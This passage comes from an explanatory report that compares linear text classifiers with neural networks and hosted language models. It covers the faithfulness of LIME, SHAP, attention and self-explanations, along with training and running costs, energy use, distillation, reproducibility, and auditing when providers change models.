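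Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that a linear model may fit badly even close to the text, and suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. In the example with equal weights, the linear model misses every probability by 0.225, so the user would clearly see that the fit is bad. With the default bandwidth, the user would not see this, because the model matches three of the four versions almost perfectly and misses only the empty one, which has very little weight.

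LIME also can't describe a rule that doesn't depend on which words are present. If a network labels every comment written in capital letters as a complaint, deleting words doesn't change the label, because the remaining words are still in capitals. All the coefficients will be close to zero, and the list won't show the rule.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random deletions are another source of uncertainty. Two runs on the same comment can produce different lists. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients stabilize as the number of versions grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of different words. Fewer may be enough in practice, which a hospital can check by running LIME several times on the same note and comparing the lists.

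### How SHAP divides a prediction among words

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the words and the payout is the prediction. Each word's share, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

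where M is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't include word i, and f(S) is the prediction when only the words in S are known. In plain terms, the software adds the words one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when word i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders. "Not bad" has two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
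|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60 |
| Average | −0.35 | +0.15 |

Adding the two shares to the 0.30 for the empty comment gives exactly the network's prediction of 0.10. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares and the starting value always add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every combination of features.

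This guarantee covers how a total is divided, but it doesn't ensure that a word's share predicts the effect of an edit. Deleting "bad" raises the probability of a complaint from 0.10 to 0.40, even though the word's share of +0.15 suggests that deleting it would lower the probability. Any method that gives each word a single number has this problem when one word changes the effect of another.

Calculating the shares exactly is impossible for most texts, since a note with 100 different words has more than 10³⁰ sets of words, so software estimates them from a sample of these sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weighting formula is replaced with one that gives the most weight to versions of the text with nearly all or nearly none of the words.

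A harder problem is what it means for a word to be unknown. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, f(S) is the average prediction over all inputs that share the known features. This is difficult to estimate, so software usually assumes that the features are independent of one another, and sometimes also that the model is linear. Words are far from independent. Suppose half of all notes contain both "shortness" and "breath" and the rest contain neither, and that a network adds 1 to the score for "shortness" and ignores "breath". For a note with both words, the two versions of SHAP give different answers:

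| | "shortness" | "breath" |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assuming independence | 0.50 | 0 |

The original definition gives credit to "breath", which the network ignores, because notes that contain "breath" also contain "shortness". Assuming that the words occur independently gives the right answer here, but it requires running the network on notes that contain one word without the other. The data contains no such notes, and a network's output can be erratic on text unlike anything in its training.

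SHAP values also depend on the comparison with an average text. For a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its feature value in the text and its average feature value. In the example of the hospital's linear model and its three comments, the absence of "good" gets the largest SHAP value for "care not bad", at +0.72. "Not" gets +0.48 and "bad" only +0.31, although "bad" contributed 1.65 to the sum. These values explain why the comment scored higher than the average comment, not what its score consists of, and a complaints officer who doesn't know this could easily misread them. Like linear weights, SHAP and LIME can also give a large value to a suppressor such as "screening".

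### Do different methods name the same words?

Researchers once hoped to read explanations from a network's attention, the fractions that show how much each word feeds into the next step. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. In one film review the attention fell on "waste", but shifting it to other words, mainly "was", left the prediction at 0.01. For two-way text classification, the average correlation between attention and another measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also found attention to be only a noisy guide to what mattered. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one, and, according to *The elephant in the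 interpretability room* (2020), proposed four tests of when it is usable. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) adds that Wiegreffe and Pinter found it hard on some tasks to train a network with very different attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side proved its case. Some developers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this for sentences in legal cases and checks the result by removing the sentences with the most attention.

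In another early study, *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) trained a linear support vector machine, boosted decision trees, a recurrent network with attention, and BERT on restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. For each text, they listed the most important words according to the model's built-in measure (weights for the linear model, attention for the two networks), LIME and SHAP. With every method, the lists from the linear model and the trees were more similar to each other than either was to the lists from the networks.

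Different models' lists of important words were more similar under LIME and SHAP than under the built-in measures, most clearly under LIME. For a review of a burrito restaurant, the ten words ranked highest by the built-in measures for the linear model and BERT had only "quick" in common, and BERT's list included a full stop. The two LIME lists shared three words: "and", "fresh" and "favorite". The researchers suggest that LIME produces more similar lists because it uses only a model's outputs, not its internal workings.

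The extra similarity could be real, since attention is a doubtful measure of what BERT relies on. It could also come from LIME itself, which describes every model as a sum of the effects of separate words. A hospital that used LIME to compare its linear model with its network might therefore wrongly conclude that they use the same evidence. Agreement between two models' labels was not a reliable sign of shared evidence either, because the lists were not always more alike when the labels matched.

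### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to reproduce the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) applied this test to SHAP and LIME in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They computed SHAP values for many training cases and averaged them into one curve per feature, which shows how many points each value of the feature adds to the prediction. A blood pressure of 140, for example, might add more points than one of 120. To predict a new case, they added up the points for all its features. They built a second predictor from LIME in the same way.

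The table shows how well these predictors identified the true outcomes on the study's classification tasks. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black-box models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive curves fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
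| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

SHAP thus conveyed most of what the black boxes had learned about the outcomes. But the interpretable model in the second row did at least as well as anything rebuilt from an explanation, without using a black box. Even the plain linear model was only 0.012 behind SHAP. These results favour Rudin's side. Someone who will see only a list of separate contributions could get one from an additive model instead, and that list would describe the model exactly. The black box's AUC is still 0.017 higher because it uses combinations of features that no such list can show.

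The explanations did less well at reproducing the black boxes' own predictions, including their mistakes. SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in those predictions and LIME for 54%. Much of LIME's shortfall arose because a penalty in its regression shrinks the coefficients. LIME's figure rose to 76% when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves.

They also deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether published quality measures scored them lower. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations scored the damaged versions higher, so a high score on such a measure isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

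All 13 of the study's real datasets were tables, although one consists largely of word frequencies from emails. Predictions from text probably depend more on combinations of words. In the "not bad" example, no sum of separate word effects can account for more than 42% of the variation in the four probabilities. The test also averages many explanations into curves, so a good result doesn't show that any single explanation is right.

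### Explanations that language models write themselves

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its own label, called a self-explanation. This is easier to read than a list of words and can describe how words combine, as in "the patient negated the complaint". But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, by predicting likely words.

One simple test is to ask the model which word was most important to its label, blank that word out and see whether the label changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two small models built on Llama 2 (2023). On 1,000 short messages labelled by sentiment, blanking out the word the smaller model named changed its label in 12% of cases.

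The model's low score partly reflects the messages, many of which contain several words that support the same label. When the researchers blanked each word in turn to find the most influential one, removing it changed the label in only 34% of cases. The model still missed most of the decisive words. In a larger test, further training on examples of influential words raised the success rate from 12% to 30%, so language models' poor explanations of their own predictions can be improved.

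The broadest recent test, reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. It relies on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and explained each answer. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a second case that differed from the first in at most two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases.

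The measure of success is normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If the observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations that don't help score 0, and misleading ones score below 0.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. For two models run repeatedly, even a perfect observer would have reached only 78% and 91%.

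Mayne and colleagues also counted how often an explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading it. This was true of 5% to 15% of all explanations, with the highest rates in the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model answered that the car should swerve into the men.

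Most of the gain may come from a sensible account of how such cases are usually decided, rather than from a model's knowledge of its own reasoning. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, for example from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 models. They see this drop as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning.

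The results also don't transfer directly to clinical notes. The researchers made the inputs by turning rows of a table into sentences, so each patient was a short list of facts such as age, type of chest pain and cholesterol level, and an observer could see exactly what had changed between two cases. In a free-text note, a network may respond to phrasing or a template heading, and it is harder to tell which notes are similar enough for the test. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst ones.

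Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole approach in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026). They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer. They also doubt that researchers can measure faithfulness by altering the input. Removing a comma can change a model's output, so a changed label may have nothing to do with the explanation. An unchanged label is also ambiguous, since models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed.

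These objections apply most strongly to tests that delete or blank out words, like the one Doi and colleagues used. They apply less to Mayne and colleagues, who used real records instead of artificial edits and measured how much the answers varied by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss predictability tests because, they say, such tests rest on the same concepts. They also accept that an explanation is unfaithful if the label stays the same after the words it marks as important are removed. Deletion tests can therefore still identify some unfaithful explanations, even if they can't show that an explanation is faithful.

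The opinion paper instead proposes treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. For example, a psychiatrist can read a patient's note to check that it mentions an earlier suicide attempt, whether or not that mention affected the score. This is a sensible way to support a doctor's own decision, but it doesn't tell a patient why the system flagged them. The paper acknowledges that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and it cites evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong.

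### Checking explanations with a linear model

A hospital that has both kinds of model could use one to check the other. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label encyclopedia entries, news items and film reviews and explain each label. A logistic regression model trained on the same tasks identified up to five words in each text that most supported the regression's own label and up to five that most contradicted it. The table shows the average share of those words that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

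| Task | Supporting words, label right | Supporting words, label wrong | Contradicting words, label right | Contradicting words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News items | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned more of the contradicting words on all three tasks. As Patil acknowledges, this doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because the contradicting words come from a different model, the linear one. The pattern might appear even if every explanation were invented after the fact, because when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong and the linear model is right, an explanation defending the wrong label will naturally mention words that count against the right one.

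A direct check on the news items found only a weak link between these supporting words and DeepSeek-R1's labels. Its accuracy was 84.8% with them removed and 85.4% with random words removed. Comparing explanations with the linear model may still help find errors. A person could start by reviewing texts whose explanations rely on words that count as evidence for another label in the linear model.

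### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability examines the lists of numbers inside the network, which the methods so far mostly ignore. A researcher might look for a pattern in those numbers that appears whenever a note mentions an earlier suicide attempt, however the clinician words it, then suppress the pattern and see whether the score falls. If it does, the pattern contributed to the score. This test provides better evidence than an explanation the model generates about itself. A pattern can also represent something that no single word conveys, such as the negation in "not bad".

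This is still far from the complete sum that a linear model provides. People name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it appears, and the name can be wrong. A pattern labelled "earlier attempt" might respond to any past hospital admission. Suppressing the pattern shows that it affects the score but not what else does, and the patterns that researchers can name usually leave part of the calculation unexplained. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the method is so complex that only people with advanced expertise can use it. A developer might use it to investigate why a network fails on one ward's notes, but a psychiatrist can't yet use it to check a single patient's score.

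## What training and running each kind of model costs

LIME runs a network 5,000 times to explain a single note. Whether that matters depends on the cost of each prediction. Published comparisons usually give a ratio, such as one model using 16,000 times as much energy as another, but even then the difference in cost can be a fraction of a cent per text.

### Counting operations

A transformer uses nearly all of its weights once for every token, each time for one multiplication and one addition. With N weights and T tokens, it therefore needs about

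operations ≈ 2 × N × T

A neural model with 8 billion weights takes 4.8 trillion operations to process a 300-token text. A linear model does one multiplication and one addition for each different term in the text. Three hundred tokens are about 225 English words, of which perhaps 150 are different, so the linear model takes about 300 operations. The neural model takes about 16 billion times as many.

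The rule leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, which adds few operations for short texts. It also counts the embedding table, where the software only looks numbers up. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) corrects for both in Laya, the encoder that Khan and Misri fine-tuned on support messages, and arrives at 76 billion operations for a message of 109 tokens.

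The difference in running time is much smaller than the millions-fold difference in operation counts. On an ordinary processor, Laya took 132 milliseconds per message, about 110 times as long as the 1.2 milliseconds for logistic regression with TF-IDF. The linear model probably spent most of its time splitting the message into words and short strings of characters. These timings are rough because other jobs were running on the same machine, and Laya used eight processor threads while the linear model used one.

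Zero-shot classification adds tokens to every text. The instructions that Zschache and Hartwig used at the German Environment Agency were 100 to 200 tokens long, often longer than the text itself. A model that reasons before it answers also generates its reasoning one token at a time, and each token takes another 2 × N operations.

### Training times

Cunha and colleagues timed the 12 methods whose accuracy they compared. Fine-tuned large language models took on average 590 times as long as the traditional methods and 8.5 times as long as the smaller networks. All the methods ran on one desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-5820K processor, 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives the time in seconds to train a model once and apply it to the test texts.

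| Dataset | Texts | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 | Llama's time ÷ logistic regression's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 1.7 | 316.5 | 4,694.6 | 2,762 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 406.7 | 8,464.0 | 51,153.5 | 126 |
| Medical abstracts | 860,424 | 10,015.9 | 57,354.2 | 345,407.9 | 34 |

The ratio was largest on the film reviews, where Llama took 2,762 times as long as logistic regression but only 78 minutes longer. On the medical abstracts, it took 34 times as long, which was almost four days longer. An average of such ratios is therefore of little use for estimating how long a particular project will take.

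The gap between large and small networks would also have been wider if both had made the same number of passes through the training texts. The small networks could make up to 20 passes, while the large ones made four.

The cost in money is modest. *Which Model Shall I Choose?* (Zong, Seltzer and colleagues, 2023) puts the rent of a comparable graphics card at $0.99 an hour. At that rate, training Llama costs about $14 on AG News and about $95 on the medical abstracts. Cunha and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning one large language model on all their datasets emitted about 170 kg of carbon dioxide, which they equate to driving a car for roughly 1,000 km. They estimate 1.2 to 6.5 kg for a traditional method.

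However, developers usually train a model more than once. Trying ten settings on each of five splits of AG News takes 50 runs, which is under six hours of computing for logistic regression and a month for Llama. Cunha and colleagues searched for good settings for their linear models but found a full search infeasible for the large ones. *An energy-based comparative analysis of common approaches to text classification* (2023) therefore counts the energy used to develop a model separately from the energy used to run it. It reports that on the LexGLUE legal tasks, the simplest methods often came very close to the large models while using far less power.

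### The energy used on 378 public objections

Zschache and Hartwig measured energy and accuracy together. Their 378 objections to plans for a German nuclear waste site each belonged to one of 14 topics. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on half of the objections, tested on the other half, and repeated this with 10 random splits. Eleven language models classified the same test texts from instructions alone. These are some of the results, with the energy and time needed for all 189 test texts:

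| Model | Accuracy | Energy (Wh) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.43 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on letter sequences (TF-IDF) | 0.41 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.45 | 5.58 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 0.51 | 48.66 | 164 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.48 | 48.60 | 162 |
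| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama, 70 billion | 0.46 | 702.06 | 2,543 |

Energy use varied by a factor of more than a million. The reasoning version of Llama used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was slightly less accurate.

The most accurate model was a linear one whose inputs were the 768 numbers of an embedding, which a pretrained network with 278 million weights computed for each text. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence in favor of models with readable weights. The two linear models that worked directly on words or letters did worse than five of the 11 language models.

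The comparison also favours the trained models, because the language models were given only the names of the topics. Two of those were "geoWK" and "Anwendung geoWK" (application of geoWK), and a model without examples can hardly infer how the organizers distinguished them. Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge this and say that in practice they would add background information to the instructions.

They repeated the experiment on four public datasets, each with 200 training texts and 200 test texts. This time a language model performed best on all four.

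| Task | Linear, words or letters (better of the two) | Linear, embeddings | Best language model | Its energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 34.15 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 8.37 |
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 38.20 |
| Emotions | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 670.40 |

The language models may have seen some of these public texts in pretraining, but they are unlikely to have seen the objections. On emotions, the winner also used far more energy to get its lead. Phi 3.5 MoE, another language model, scored 0.60 with 8.82 Wh, about one seventy-sixth of the energy the winner used.

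Energy use also depended on the hardware. Adding graphics cards shortened the runs but saved no energy, and splitting a 70-billion-parameter model across two computers doubled its energy use. For a small model that returned only a label, the powerful H100 card used twice as much energy as the older V100. On any one system, energy use rose almost in proportion to running time, so an office without a power meter can compare models by timing them on the same system.

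### The price of an extra correct answer

A ratio of energy use doesn't tell a buyer whether the better model is worth its cost. A more useful figure is the extra cost of each additional correct answer:

(cost per text of model A − cost per text of model B) / (accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

On the news texts, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights used 34.15 Wh, about 16,000 times as much as the 0.0021 Wh used by the linear model on embeddings. Llama classified 176 of the 200 texts correctly and the linear model 166. Each of the ten extra correct answers therefore took 3.4 Wh, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in 20 minutes, and cost a tenth of a cent at an assumed electricity price of $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

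The ratio is also much less certain than the cost of an extra correct answer. The measuring software read the power only every 15 seconds, which is far too infrequent for a model that finishes in a fraction of a second, and it estimated the processor's consumption from its rated maximum. If the 0.0021 Wh were wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio would be 1,600 or 160,000, but the cost of an extra correct answer would hardly change.

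Electricity costs less than renting the GPU. By the study's formula relating energy to running time, the news texts took about four minutes on an H100. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is about 20 cents, or 2 cents for each of the ten extra correct answers. Refiling ten misplaced documents would cost an office more than that in staff time.

Labelling training data can cost far more than computing. Zong and colleagues compared the two costs for classifying film reviews, at a labelling price of 1.2 cents per review. Logistic regression needed 25,000 labelled reviews to reach 87.9% accuracy, which would cost $300. BERT reached 87.6% with 400, which would cost $4.80. Training BERT and classifying 100,000 reviews would add about 50 cents in graphics card rental. The linear model costs almost nothing to run, but it would need to classify about 65 million reviews before that saving covered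 the cost of the extra labels.

BERT does particularly well on film reviews, and the difference was smaller on newsgroup topics. But a clinician or a lawyer has to label the texts for a high-stakes task, and their time costs much more than 1.2 cents per text.

### Prices in late 2026

Most users of large language models pay a provider by the token. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared such prices in January 2026 with the cost of running fine-tuned encoders on two rented processor cores, without a graphics card. For film reviews the results were:

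| Model | Macro-F1 | Dollars per million reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 92.7 | 12 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.8 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 96.1 | 843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 96.5 | 1,175 |

Adding a few examples to GPT-4o's instructions raised the price to $1,538 and improved the score by less than a tenth of a point. On AG News, the encoders were cheaper and more accurate than either language model.

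Prices have since fallen so far that the cheapest language models cost about as much as an encoder. According to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. In early 2023, Zong and colleagues paid the equivalent of $20 per million tokens for GPT-3. At Luna's rates, the tokens that GPT-4o used would cost $34 per million reviews, or half as much if the user can wait for the results. Valdes Gonzalez did not test Luna, so a buyer would still have to check its accuracy.

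The strongest models cost much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the hospital sends Fable a 300-token note with 150 tokens of instructions, and gets back a five-token label:

(450 × $8 + 5 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0038

If Fable classified one more note in a hundred correctly than a free alternative, each extra correct answer would cost 38 cents, or $2.38 with 500 tokens of reasoning per note. Neither amount should influence the choice of classifier when searching for patients at risk of suicide. But a LIME explanation that used 5,000 altered copies of a note would cost $19, even without reasoning.

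### When cost decides

Cost does determine the choice of model at very large volumes. Suppose a social media company classifies a billion posts a day, each as long as the hospital's note. Fable would cost $3.8 million a day. Luna would cost $47,500 a day, or about $17 million a year. DistilBERT would cost around $12,000 a day at the prices Valdes Gonzalez used. A linear model would cost less than $100 a day, if its running time grows in proportion to text length.

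The company could run the linear model on every post and send a language model only those it classified with low confidence. If these made up 1% of posts, the cost of running Luna would fall to $475 a day. But any abusive post that the linear model cleared with high confidence would never reach Luna.

A large model can also be too slow for some uses, such as a chat service that checks each message before delivering it. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests on short film-review sentences, DistilBERT typically took 98 milliseconds, GPT-4o took 377 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took almost 1,400. One in 20 Claude requests took more than two seconds.

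If the texts may not leave the building, the hospital can't use an outside provider and has to run the model itself. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB of graphics memory at two bytes per weight. Zschache and Hartwig needed two H100 cards or eight smaller A30s for models of this size. If a suitable server costs $100,000, lasts four years and processes 100,000 notes a year, each note costs 25 cents before electricity. That is more than 60 times Fable's price, mainly because the server would be idle most of the time. Fine-tuned encoders don't need such a server, since those in the film-review comparison ran on two processor cores with 2 GB of memory. Khan and Tiwari's linear models averaged 2.3 MB and would run on any office computer.

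Frequent retraining also favours linear models. In a large lawsuit, lawyers may label documents in batches and retrain the classifier after each one. If they had as many documents as there are texts in AG News, retraining would take seven minutes with logistic regression and 14 hours with Llama on the same desktop computer. A company that must retrain its spam filter every hour to catch new kinds of spam could not use Llama without buying more hardware.

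### Smaller networks and distillation

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which reduces the compute needed to run the model. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, used half as much compute as the original on film reviews and scored 0.7 points lower.

Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 of Laya's 28 layers, which cut accuracy from 88.0% to 54.6%. They then distilled the full network into the shortened one by training it to match the full network's probabilities on 2,818 messages. This took at most ten minutes on a graphics card and needed no labels. Accuracy recovered to 87.4%, with about 43% fewer operations per message than the full network. Training the shortened network on the original labels instead worked equally well, at 88.1%.

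Although their accuracy was similar, the student and the full network disagreed on 8.6% of the test messages. They disagreed on 45% of questions from public knowledge tests, which were unlike anything in the student's training data, though the full network itself was right on only 37% of those questions. If the hospital tests a large network and then installs a distilled copy, it has to repeat the tests on the copy.

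The same is true of compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Rounding Laya's weights to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of weights, changed only 0.5% of its decisions and shrank the file by 41%. A ready-made 8-bit setting in the PyTorch software library made Laya up to twice as fast but changed 30% of its decisions. Khan and Tiwari traced nearly all the damage to one type of layer.

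Even the fastest compressed neural network timed took 40 times as long per message as logistic regression. But one network can answer many different questions, whereas each new question requires another linear model with its own labelled texts.

A language model can also label the training texts for a cheaper classifier. At Fable's price, labelling 10,000 notes would cost $38, and a smaller model like DistilBERT, trained on those labels, could classify later notes for about a thousandth of a cent each. The labels could instead train a linear text model, which would have readable weights but couldn't learn distinctions that depend on word order. Either classifier would also learn the language model's mistakes, so a person should check a sample of the labels. Zong and colleagues had a market researcher correct GPT-3's labels for 3,000 survey answers, which took 5.5 hours and cost 7.2 cents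 per answer.

### The shared cost of pretraining

Zschache and Hartwig left pretraining out of their energy figures because nobody knows how many users share it. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing among existing models, since the developer has already used that energy and the hospital's choice won't change it. A provider's price per token also includes whatever share of the pretraining expense the provider wants to recover, so adding the cost of pretraining separately would count that share twice.

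How much pretraining adds to the computation per text depends on how many texts the model classifies. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, more than classification does, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, as many as using it to classify 150 billion texts of 300 tokens. If the model classified 15 trillion such texts, pretraining would add about 1% to the operations for each one. But an agency that pretrained its own model to sort a million objections of that length would use about 150,000 times as many operations for pretraining as for sorting.

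A comparison that includes pretraining compute has to include it for both linear and neural models, because the linear model that performed best on the nuclear waste objections used embeddings from a pretrained network. Only the models that worked on words or letters needed no pretraining.

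## What an auditor can check, and what reasons the law requires

Pretraining also limits what an outsider can check, because companies that build large language models rarely publish the training texts. An auditor may want to trace a classifier's behaviour to its training data, list everything it can react to, reproduce a past decision, measure errors by group, find cues nobody expected, and confirm that a fix worked. The table compares these tasks for a linear text model, a network the hospital fine-tuned from public weights, and a hosted language model, which runs on its provider's computers. A guarantee holds for every possible text, while a sample covers only the texts the auditor tried.

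| Task | Linear text model | Fine-tuned open network | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything it can react to | Guarantee | Sample | Sample |
| Reproduce a past decision | Guarantee | Nearly exact | No guarantee |
| Trace a behaviour to training data | Exact word counts | Labelled texts only | Not possible from outside |
| Measure errors by group | Sample | Sample | Sample |
| Find an unexpected cue | On the list, but easy to miss | Sample | Sample |
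| Confirm that a fix worked | Guarantee for one word, sample for the rest | Sample | Sample, until the model changes |

For the linear model, the auditor needs the model file, the code that turns text into numbers, and the labelled training texts. For the fine-tuned network, the auditor also needs the same software and, ideally, the same type of graphics card. For the hosted model, the auditor needs an account and the exact instructions the hospital used, and usually can't get anything more.

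A linear model's score depends only on terms in its vocabulary. If neither "Shaniqua" nor "Stephanie" is in that vocabulary, an auditor knows without running a test that swapping one name for the other can't change any score. A neural network splits every name into tokens from its vocabulary, so any name can affect the score, as can spelling, punctuation or word order. An auditor can't feasibly test every possible text, since 50,000 words make 2.5 billion two-word texts.

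### Reproducing a past decision

If a patient disputes a label from last spring, an auditor with the comment, the saved linear model, the text-processing code and the cut-off can redo the sum and get the same label. Retraining can also give an identical model. When Verma ran his fake-news experiments twice, the linear models' results matched to the last bit. He expected DistilBERT's results to match only to about three decimal places.

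A neural network's output can vary for the same input because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. On a hosted service, the order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) also write in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different graphics cards.

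*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible variation when a model is nearly certain, with token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear complaints will therefore almost always keep their labels, but labels may change for borderline comments, which are probably the ones people dispute most.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens, and users can reduce the variation by setting it to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this lowered the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on a repeated question from 13.3% to 2.8%, and the rate for GPT-4.1-mini from 13.9% to 7.9%. Both are small, older models, and they were judging other models' answers, which may be harder than sorting comments.

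A newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also changed some of its labels when run again. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had it label about 60,000 news comments for toxicity and then label them again in a later batch. The second run changed 2.4% of the labels, or roughly 1,500.

The hospital can log every text, instruction and label to prove what the system returned. But someone must still be able to run the old model for the auditor to find out what the system would have returned for a slightly different comment.

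### Models that change without notice

Users of a hosted model can't be sure that the version they used still exists. Google's Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring toxicity, stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and shuts down at the end of the year. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun the model to check its past scores.

A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. They then compared one day's records with the next:

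S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the average log probabilities of token t on the two days, and n is the number of tokens. Rounding noise moves S a little. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The method detected 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a change in the probabilities after "x" may not affect any label that matters to the hospital. It also works only on endpoints that return token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace did.

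Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. The hospital could have downloaded such a model and kept it fixed, so the risk comes from renting a model rather than from using a neural one.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic tests that block an update if it breaks the user's application. The hospital could keep 500 labelled notes and test the model on them every week. Each test would cost about $2 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. However, the hospital can refuse an update only while the provider still offers the earlier version.

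The same paper cites a fall in GPT-4's rate of directly executable code from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and says this happened without a version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind those figures compared explicitly different versions. The figures are evidence of how much an update can matter, but not of secret changes.

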